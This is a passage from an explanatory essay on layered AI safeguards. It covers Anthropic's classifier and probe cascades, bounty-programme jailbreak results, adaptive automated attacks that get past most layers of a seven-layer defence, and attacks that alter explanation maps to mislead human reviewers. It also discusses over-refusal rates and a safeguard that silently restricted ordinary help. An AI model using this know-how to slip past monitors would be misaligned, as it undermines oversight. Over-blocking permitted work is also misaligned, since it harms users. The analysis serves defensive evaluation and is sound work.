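The prototype had a much bigger problem: it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of permitted subjects. In tests, automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time against the guarded model, according to Anthropic's later summary. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

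People therefore spent thousands of hours attacking a different system from the one with the tolerable refusal rate. Anthropic's summary also mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bounty programme.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% against the normal model. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The second classifier caught three quarters of the attacks that the first had let through. Determining whether the two fail independently would also require the output classifier's miss rate when used alone.

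### The successor

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the first version and found jailbreaks that neither classifier caught, because each checked only its own half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question that prompted it. This worked better but increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

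The researchers used a cascade to reduce compute. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger classifier that uses more compute. Since the first classifier doesn't refuse exchanges itself, the researchers could set it to flag them on weak evidence without annoying users.

In the final version, the first check is not a separate model at all. As a language model writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results:

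z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A high z means that the activations resemble those in training examples where the model was producing harmful content. The system smooths the score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. Training puts most of the weight on the tokens with the highest harm scores. Otherwise the probe would learn to score harmless openings as harmful, because harmful and harmless answers can begin with the same words.

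The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines both scores:

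final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses any exchange whose final score is above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −2 instead, the final score is +0.2 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let the exchange pass.

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounty programmes against each design. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

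| System | Computing cost of safeguards (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for a large drop in extra computing is convincing. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the final version at roughly 1% of what the model itself uses.

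The final version's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues set up for a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper. The cascade without a probe refused less often than the final version.

The evidence that the final version is harder to break than the cascade is also weak. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They had found none for the two-stage cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme did break that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

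A cascade also differs from ordinary defence in depth, in which either of two layers can block an attack by itself, so the attack has to get past both. In a cascade, an attack that the first-stage probe misses never reaches the second classifier, so strengthening the second classifier doesn't help against it. The officer at the airport gate likewise saw only the travellers whom the machines had flagged.

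A cascade reduces false alarms because the system refuses a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it. During a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused fewer than 1% of those exchanges. Anthropic has to set the probe's threshold low enough to pass on nearly every attack, but it can test this only against known attacks.

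### Safeguards added in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) presents them as one layer of defence in depth, alongside training the model to decline and searching past conversations for patterns of misuse. As a deliberate safety margin, the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so somebody who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was not dangerous.

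Despite this margin, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its release. Amazon researchers had reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It found that several weaker models could do what the report described, which suggests that the attack had got no further than the margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but, the company says, flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

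In August, by contrast, the company reduced how often its biology classifiers divert questions from Fable 5 to a less capable model, a switch it calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer more questions itself, including how to read laboratory results and what symptoms might mean.

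*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer layer that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to assess the conversation. Claude then outputs the kind of harm involved (if any), a priority for human review, whether it refused, and one sentence on what led to the assessment. On Fable 5, with 1% false positives, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

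Those percentages use the stronger classifier as the reference, so they cannot count misuse that both methods overlook. That could matter because a user who has persuaded a model that a request is innocent may also have persuaded it to say so in the assessment. However, Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified, so its failures must sometimes differ from those of the other layers.

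### Whether the layers multiply

Safety engineers often picture layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. Sharma and colleagues use this picture for their classifiers. For two layers, a short formula gives how often both fail together.

Suppose two layers see every attack and either can block it. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates and φ the correlation between their misses. The joint miss rate is then

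p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is the product of the miss rates. The second part measures how much more often the layers miss together than they would by chance. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation φ | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 3.7% | 63% |
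| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.30 between the layers' misses nearly quadruples the joint miss rate. The second layer is still worth having, but it helps much less than the product of the two miss rates implies.

The gap between the combined failure rates of independent and correlated layers widens as designers add more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual circumstances to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

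They apply this to seven methods of making AI systems behave safely and tentatively find that many share the same weaknesses. One is that developers may not be willing to spend money or give up performance for safety. This can disable every layer at once, since an operator who finds the safeguards too expensive may switch off several together. Cutting the extra computing from 23.7% to about 1% may therefore have improved the safety of Anthropic's models as much as better detection did.

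Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and deciding each output by a vote among the versions. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran all of them on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

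Separate teams can fail together without copying from each other, because some inputs are simply harder than others. Imagine that one attack in ten is hard to spot. Each of two layers misses 55% of the hard attacks and 5% of the rest, which makes 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently on any given attack, both miss

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of attacks,

more than three times what multiplication predicts. An attacker who learns to send only hard attacks gets past both layers 30% of the time.

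The designer's next step depends on the cause. If two layers share a weakness, the designer can replace one with a different kind of layer. If the attacks are hard for every kind of layer, a replacement will help much less.

Some evidence supports choosing layers that differ in kind. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in checks on AI agents' actions, though the test had no adaptive attacker. A rule layer and a model judge together missed 1.3% of dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.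 Two model judges together missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%.

Cunningham and colleagues recorded attempts by attackers who were not trying to beat the probe. Two layers can appear independent when tested on past attacks and still fail together against an attacker trying to beat both.

### A seven-layer defence under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed applied that harder test to seven layers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026). They knew of no earlier work that measured whether any two language-model safeguards fail on the same inputs. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, and they used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request, an automated search looked for a working prompt using information about the defence it faced, typically trying 720 candidates.

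| Layer | What it does | Attacks that succeed past it | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual-looking text, without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the model | 75% | 15% |
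| Guard model | A separate model that judges requests and answers | 3% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | A standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies and takes a vote | 65% | 20% |
| All seven together | | 2% | 83% |

Five of the seven layers made no measurable difference to the attacker. The guard model provided nearly all the protection, and all seven layers together were not measurably better than the guard model alone.

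The middle-layer probe resembles the first stage of Anthropic's system. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts that the search produced. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. This result is evidence against that as a general rule, though Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a far larger model, and people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system that contains it.

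Alotaibi and Ahmed then calculated φ for all 21 pairs of layers. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, it ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The researchers had also run the same search three times against the model with no defence. Any two of those runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average φ of 0.620. Only five pairs of layers exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the baseline differed from one another by up to 0.094. On this evidence, the failures of two different layers overlap no more than the successes of two runs against the undefended model, so the φ values don't show that the layers share serious weaknesses.

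This does not mean that the layers are independent, since an independent pair would have a φ near zero. Something made the failures coincide, but the experiment does not show whether it was the layers. Some requests are harder to get the model to answer than others, and adjusting for this lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty therefore explained 71% of the correlation by that calculation and 83% by another. It explained only 34% in a repeat of the experiment on Llama-2, a model that refuses much more readily.

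The remainder could arise because all the layers surround the same model and may inherit its weaknesses, because the requests came from one benchmark, or because the same automated grader judged every answer. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not change the underlying model while keeping the defences fixed. They also could not measure correlation properly for the guard model, which almost never failed and so left too few failures to compare.

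Another problem with using these correlations is that the formula for the joint miss rate requires data on whether two layers miss the same prompt, but the search wrote new prompts for each layer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all the layers on the same 800 prompts, two layers had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither had blocked anything.

They therefore attacked the assembled defence directly, leaving out the guard model because it hid the effect of the other six layers. In separate tests of those six, 47% of requests had got past every layer, so they would have expected the same success rate against the combined layers. The actual rate was 57%. The best single layer let through 65%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points expected from the separate tests.

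Even the guard model's excellent result depended on the attack used. The first automated attack got past it 3% of the time, but a second, which worked differently and tried only 24 candidates per request, got past it 19% of the time. A company that tested with only the first attack would have concluded that one layer was enough.

These tests used small, old models and single prompts, so the percentages are a poor guide to a product like Claude. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, adding up the results for separate layers gave too favourable an answer. That finding does carry over, and it supports the legal reading that a provider must test the whole system by attacking it.

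### False alarms and unexplained refusals

When any layer can block a request, each layer can add false alarms. If each of seven layers wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block 6.8% if their mistakes are independent and up to 7% if the mistakes never overlap. The total is lower when the layers tend to block the same harmless requests. A designer who picks layers for their differences will therefore tend to get more false alarms along with fewer misses.

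In the seven-layer study, the combined defence refused far more harmless requests than such a sum suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle-layer probe to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the benchmark, which deliberately resemble harmful ones. Separate tests of the seven layers suggested that together they would refuse 60 of those 100 requests, but the assembled defence refused 83. On Llama-2, which already refused half of the harmless requests on its own, it refused all 100. No attack succeeded against that version in 300 attempts, but a model that refused every request would have achieved the same result.

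Because attacks are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even when the refusal rate is low. Suppose that 100 out of ten million exchanges are real attempts to get weapons information. A system that refuses 0.05% of all traffic turns down 5,000 exchanges. At least 98% of those refusals are mistakes, and the people refused by mistake are the ones who most need an explanation.

Layers make that explanation harder to give. The seven layers together refused 83 harmless requests, 23 of which had passed every layer when each was tested separately. Those 23 refusals came from the combination of layers, for instance because one layer changed the text that another then judged. Anthropic's weighted score can have the same effect, as in the example where the classifier alone would have let the exchange continue.

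The probe is a weighted sum, like the matcher at the airport gate, so an engineer can calculate exactly how much each activation contributed to a refusal. Unlike the matcher's features, which were similarity, pose and lighting, the probe's are many thousands of unnamed numbers, so the attribution would be faithful but nobody could understand it. Tools that translate internal activity into text may eventually help developers interpret it.

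Telling users which layer refused them can also help attackers, because it shows them which defences they have already passed.

Hiding the refusal entirely is worse for honest users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a safeguard in Fable 5 restricted help with developing advanced language models without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic and at first defended it. The company then told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

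When Anthropic blocks a Fable 5 user's cybersecurity request, it now tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user can then rephrase the question, allow for the answer being weaker, or complain. The notice could also safely name the broad subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, because an attacker already knows what they asked about. More specific reasons, such as the one-sentence explanation from self-assessment, are more useful to the staff who review flagged conversations, because they can check the reason against the conversation itself.

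## Image classifiers trained to withstand attack, and their explanations

Anthropic's classifiers check a language model's traffic from outside, but a developer can also harden a model itself so that small changes to an input no longer change its output. Researchers have done much of this work on image classifiers, and some noticed that the hardened models also gave explanations that people found easier to read. If that were generally true, developers could get adversarial resistance and explainability from the same training. However, an attacker can change the explanation without changing the decision, and a model that resists evasion may still be vulnerable to this.

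### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the size of δ at most ε.

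θ is the model's weights, x is a training image and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. As before, δ is the attacker's change and ε is its maximum allowed size. The inner maximization finds the most damaging change to each image. The outer minimization then finds the weights that give the lowest average loss on the changed images.

Adversarial training alternates between searching for the small change to an image that most raises the network's loss and updating the weights to reduce that loss. The loss is too irregular for anyone to calculate the worst change exactly, so the search follows the gradient. It repeatedly shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any that has moved more than ε from its original value. The training program then updates the weights using the altered image and its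 original label. It has to run a new search for every update because a change that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

Such a search could miss a worse change. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places but at very similar losses, so an attacker who follows gradients probably would not find a much worse change. The result does not rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients don't lead to.

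### One training step by hand

With a linear classifier the worst change can be worked out exactly. Imagine a very simple version of the liveness check at the airport gate. It measures how still the face is and how shiny the skin is, both relative to a typical live face, and flags a mask if the weighted sum is above zero. The weights are 1.0 for stillness and 0.7 for shine. One training image shows a mask with a stillness of 0.4 and a shine of 0.1:

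score = 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.47

The check correctly flags this mask. Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3, perhaps by moving their jaw and powdering the mask. Both weights are positive, so the attacker does best to lower both features by the full amount, to 0.1 and −0.2:

score = 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.04

The mask gets through. Such an attacker can lower any linear classifier's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which here is 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51.

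The outer update follows the inner search. Let the loss for a mask be 1 minus the score while the score is below 1. To reduce this loss, a training step multiplies each feature's value by a step size and adds the result to the feature's weight. The step size here is 1 to keep the numbers simple. Ordinary training therefore adds the original values, 0.4 and 0.1, while adversarial training adds the attacked values, 0.1 and −0.2.

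| | Weights | Score without attack | Most an attacker can take off | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| After an ordinary step | 1.4 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| After an adversarial step | 1.1 and 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

After the ordinary step, the detector is more confident about the unaltered mask but still misses the attacked one. After the adversarial step, it barely catches both. The adversarial step lowered the weight on shine because an attacker can change shine by 0.3, while this mask is only 0.1 shinier than a live face. The hardened detector therefore makes less use of a feature that helps tell masks from faces when nobody is attacking.

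### What resistance costs in accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that a classifier sometimes cannot resist attack without losing ordinary accuracy. Their example has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages the weak features can be right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each weak feature slightly towards the wrong side can make it wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, attacked or not. On these data, no classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right more than 19% of the time under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the features themselves.

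The pattern was similar for real photographs. Tsipras and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. An ordinary model classified 92.20% of unaltered photographs correctly but none under attack. The hardened model classified 79.57% of unaltered photographs correctly and 41.93% under attack.

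Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, a model trained against small changes classified unaltered images as well as an ordinary model did. With few training examples, adversarial training even improved accuracy on unaltered images, because the attacked images served as extra data.

Hardened models have improved a great deal since those results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 hardened models on four tracks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with the best ordinary models. The table gives the most resistant model on three of those tracks. CIFAR-100 has photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

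| Test set | Largest change to a colour value | Most resistant model, under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

In 2017 the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, so 75.28% is real progress. It is still about 18 points below the same model's accuracy without an attack and 24 points below the best ordinary model. The hardened model also misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered photographs, nearly 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.5%. In a security system, many of those extra mistakes would affect honest users.

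Part of the difference in accuracy comes from model design rather than the hardening. Hardened ImageNet models were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the system that lost the least accuracy on ordinary images (4.3 points) combined a hardened classifier with an ordinary one.

The accuracy figures under attack are probably somewhat too high, because RobustBench runs the same four attacks against every model, and an adaptive attack designed for one particular model could succeed more often. The figures also cover only small changes to colour values, not physical disguises. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

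Keeping a hardened model secret makes it somewhat harder to attack. The network that classified 46% of images correctly against an attacker with full access classified more than 64% correctly against attacks built without access to it. An operator who relied on secrecy would therefore lose a good deal of accuracy under attack, but not all of it, if the weights leaked.

### Why hardened models have clearer gradients

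Tsipras and colleagues also drew the gradients as pictures, called saliency maps or attribution maps, in which the strength of each pixel indicates how much a small change there would affect the loss. The map looked like random noise for an ordinary model, but for a hardened model it showed edges and other features that people would recognise in the photograph.

They then made much larger changes to the photographs, again by following the gradients. With an ordinary model, the result still looked like the original photograph with added noise, but with a hardened model it often looked like something from another category. Their explanation is that people do not notice the small changes used in adversarial training, so a model that learns to ignore them relies on features closer to the ones people use. They described these experiments as exploratory.

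Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found a geometrical reason. Take a linear classifier that decides by whether the weighted sum w · x is above or below zero. Its gradient is simply w, and the shortest distance from an input x to the decision boundary is

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cosine of the angle between x and w|,

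where ‖x‖ is the length of x. An attacker has to move the input at least this far to change the decision. The distance is greatest when w points in the same direction as x or exactly the opposite one, so that the gradient, drawn as a picture, looks like the image itself or its negative. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity alignment. For this kind of classifier, being hard to attack and having a gradient that resembles the image are the same thing.

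The mask detector behaves this way. Before the training step, the mask was 0.385 from the boundary. The ordinary step increased this distance to 0.397, and the adversarial step increased it to 0.406. The maximum possible with any weights is 0.412.

Etmann and colleagues tested whether the link holds for neural networks, which are not linear. They trained a series of models on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, hardening them to different degrees by penalising steep gradients instead of by adversarial training. The more resistant models had higher median alignment, although on the digits the effect levelled off. When individual images were compared, those with higher alignment were further from the boundary on the digits, but there was no visible relationship on ImageNet. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet models being much further from linear.

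An operator usually looks at one image at a time. A clear explanation map for one flagged photograph does not indicate that the decision on that photograph would be hard to overturn, even if the model as a whole is more resistant to attack and easier to interpret.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) examines why most of the pixels in these maps are close to zero. It finds that adversarial training reduces the average sum of the gradient's absolute values. The reason can be seen in the mask detector, where the attacker could lower the output by ε times the sum of the weights, so a smaller sum means less damage. Penalties on such sums tend to push small values to zero, which leaves a few bright pixels on a dark background. When Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a linear classifier for handwritten digits, the sum of its weights fell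 from 41.08 to 13.69.

### Attacks that change only the explanation

An operator may use an attribution map to decide where to look. Suppose an airport scanner correctly flags a bag with a knife in it, but a smuggler has made the map highlight a hairdryer. The officer examines the hairdryer, finds nothing wrong and lets the bag go. The attack succeeds even though the model classified the bag correctly, because it misled the officer, who is the next layer of defence.

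The scanner is invented, but Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked digital photographs in this way. They searched for a small change that kept the label the same and altered the map as much as possible. One network still correctly classified a photograph as a trailer truck, but the map moved to the cloud above the truck. They tested three attribution methods on 512 ImageNet photographs and could change the maps from all three. The hardest to attack was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one.

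Even random noise changed the maps considerably. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed each pixel at random by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Maps this unstable could mislead an operator even without an attacker, for instance if the camera is noisy.

Explanations that identify the most influential training examples had the same weakness. For a photograph of a sunflower, the explanation at first listed images of similar sunflowers. After an attack, it listed pink and red roses, although the model was even more confident that the photograph showed a sunflower.

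These attacks work because a neural network's output can stay the same while its gradient changes. The steepest way up a mountain is always at right angles to the contour line, so a walker who follows a contour around a sharp ridge stays at the same height while the uphill direction changes quickly. Similarly, an attacker can move an image along a contour of constant output, and the gradient, which is the uphill direction, changes wherever the contour bends.

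The more sharply a contour of the model's output bends, the less an attacker has to change the input to alter the explanation. Suppose a model has two features and its gradient points entirely along the first, so the explanation attributes the output to that feature alone. If the contour bends like a circle with a radius of 0.1, moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by 57 degrees. The explanation then gives the second feature more weight than the first (0.84 against 0.54), though the output is the same. If the radius is 10, the same move turns the gradient by about half a degree. A linear model's contours do not bend, so this attack cannot change its gradient.

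Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this into a limit on how much an attacker can achieve:

change in the map ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the contour.

Here the map is the gradient scaled to length 1, and the curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. The limit can be very loose in practice because two images that look almost identical may be far apart along a winding contour.

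Dombrowski and colleagues also gave the attacker more control. Ghorbani and colleagues had mostly tried to disturb the map or shift its focus, whereas this attack could reproduce a map of the attacker's choice. The search looks for an altered image that makes the sum of two terms small:

(distance between the new map and the chosen map)² + γ × (change in the model's output)².

γ sets how strongly the search penalises changes to the model's output. In one example, the attribution map was altered to display the words "this explanation was manipulated". Attacks on 100 images for each of six explanation methods closely reproduced the chosen maps without changing any classification. The model's output typically changed by about a thousandth.

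### An attack that needs only outputs and explanations

Both attacks used the model's gradients, which an outsider would not normally have. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, November 2025) removed that requirement. The attacker sees only the model's predictions and explanations, and makes a single change without repeated search.

To attack a photograph of a dog, the attacker first finds the model's second-ranked label, say "cat". The attacker then takes a photograph that the model confidently classifies as a cat, generates an explanation of that classification, and picks out the pixels that counted most towards "cat". The attacker blends those pixels faintly into the dog photograph. The model still labels the photograph "dog", but the cat pixels change the explanation.

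The strength of the evidence depends on the model. In a typical test, the attacker used the top 10% of the cat's favourable pixel values, mixed in at a strength of 3%. For ViT-B16, an image model with the same basic design as language models, the total change in the explanation was 71.9% of its original size, compared with 31.5% for random noise. For ResNet-18, an older kind of network, the attack changed the explanation by 37.6%, only slightly more than the 35.4% for noise. With only the top 1% of pixel values, noise changed ResNet-18's explanations more than the attack did. Across the tests, the model's confidence usually moved by less than 5 percentage points.

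The attack also disturbed the photographs somewhat more than the noise did, which may explain part of its advantage. A large change in a map is also less useful to an attacker than a chosen one. The smuggler needs the map to highlight the hairdryer, and Pesce and colleagues do not show that their method can do this.

Still, two of the results matter for the design of security systems. ViT-B16's predictions changed less than ResNet-18's, but its explanations changed more, so a model can have steadier decisions and less stable explanations at the same time. The attack also uses the system's own explanations as its raw material. An operator who shows maps only to trained staff prevents an outsider from carrying out the attack as described, whereas a public service that returns a map with every answer supplies what the attacker needs. (Gradients released in this way can also help someone copy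 the model.)

### Making explanations harder to manipulate

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the attribution method isn't necessarily at fault. A gradient map correctly describes the sensitivity of a fragile network both before and after the attack, which suggests that changing the network should help more than inventing another kind of map.

Dombrowski and colleagues nevertheless had some success by changing only the explanation. Many neural networks are built from flat pieces that meet at sharp creases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, explains that the gradient jumps at a crease even though the output changes smoothly. Dombrowski and colleagues rounded off the creases only when they computed the map. This recovered the original map from manipulated images in one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad, which averages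 the maps of many noisy copies of the image, typically needs 10 to 50.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the rounding can still target the rounded map directly, though this is considerably harder. Rounding also makes the map less faithful, because it describes a smoother network than the one that made the decision.

Classifiers can also be trained against attacks on their explanations. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a method that searches for the change to an image that most alters its explanation map, then penalises the difference between the original and altered maps. On handwritten digits, this made the maps much more stable and hardly affected accuracy. But the digits are an easy test, and ordinary adversarial training barely reduces accuracy on them either.

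*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that ordinary adversarial training only partly protects explanations. It made saliency maps sparser and usually more stable when the input changed, but it could make them less stable under changes that left the prediction the same, which are the changes an attacker on explanations looks for. Adding a small component that smooths the network's internal signals made the maps more stable on several datasets and network designs, and people rated the resulting explanations more highly.

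*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still consistently highlight a misleading part of the image. It proposes that adversarial training also bring the explanation into line with the regions that ought to matter. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, this would mean penalising maps that highlight the background.

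That could teach the model to stop using the snow. It could also teach the model to produce approved maps while still using it, since Dombrowski and colleagues showed that maps and decisions can change separately. Testing the model on photographs without snow would show which had happened.

The attacks discussed so far come from someone who supplies the input, but the developer may be the dishonest party. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that common explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP can be made to give innocent reasons for the decisions of a model that discriminates.

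### How far the good news reaches

A clearer gradient map is not necessarily a good explanation, because a gradient measures how the classifier's output would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much that pixel contributed to the decision. The airport matcher's gradients, for example, were the same for every traveller, so they could not show what had counted against a particular person.

People may also prefer the maps of hardened models partly because the maps resemble the photograph. An outline of a face looks reasonable to an officer, but it does not show which facial features made the matcher reject a traveller. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment, the match between map and image, with interpretability. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero and add nothing to alignment. A map might rightly highlight a gap where a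 stroke is missing, but this would not raise its alignment.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four hardened ImageNet classifiers to generate test images and evaluated 17 others from RobustBench. It concluded that resistance to attack does not guarantee human-like categories. This weakens the idea that a model trained to ignore what people ignore will also rely on what people rely on.

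The benefits may be smaller still outside images. Adversarial training seems to help with photographs because many changes to them go unnoticed by people and shouldn't affect the answer. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of changes depends on the subject. In text, replacing "now" with "not" alters one letter and reverses the meaning. In a loan application, monthly income can change by as little as €10, but a change from employed to unemployed is never small.

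*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) cites work that found serious failures of explanation in language models, similar to those in image models, and argues that new explanation methods will not be enough unless the models also improve. Pesce and colleagues expect that their attack could also apply to text and tables, although they tested it only on images. The evidence that hardening makes gradients clearer, however, comes from photographs and handwritten digits, so a lender that hardens a credit-scoring model has little reason to expect that this will also make the reasons for its refusals clearer.

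## Credit scoring: explanations that reveal the model

Data protection law requires lenders in the European Union to explain automated refusals, however complicated their models are. The leading ruling on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute over a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month.

An Austrian phone company refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold the rest. Even this explanation was doubtful, since the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city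 of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK went to court again, and the court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

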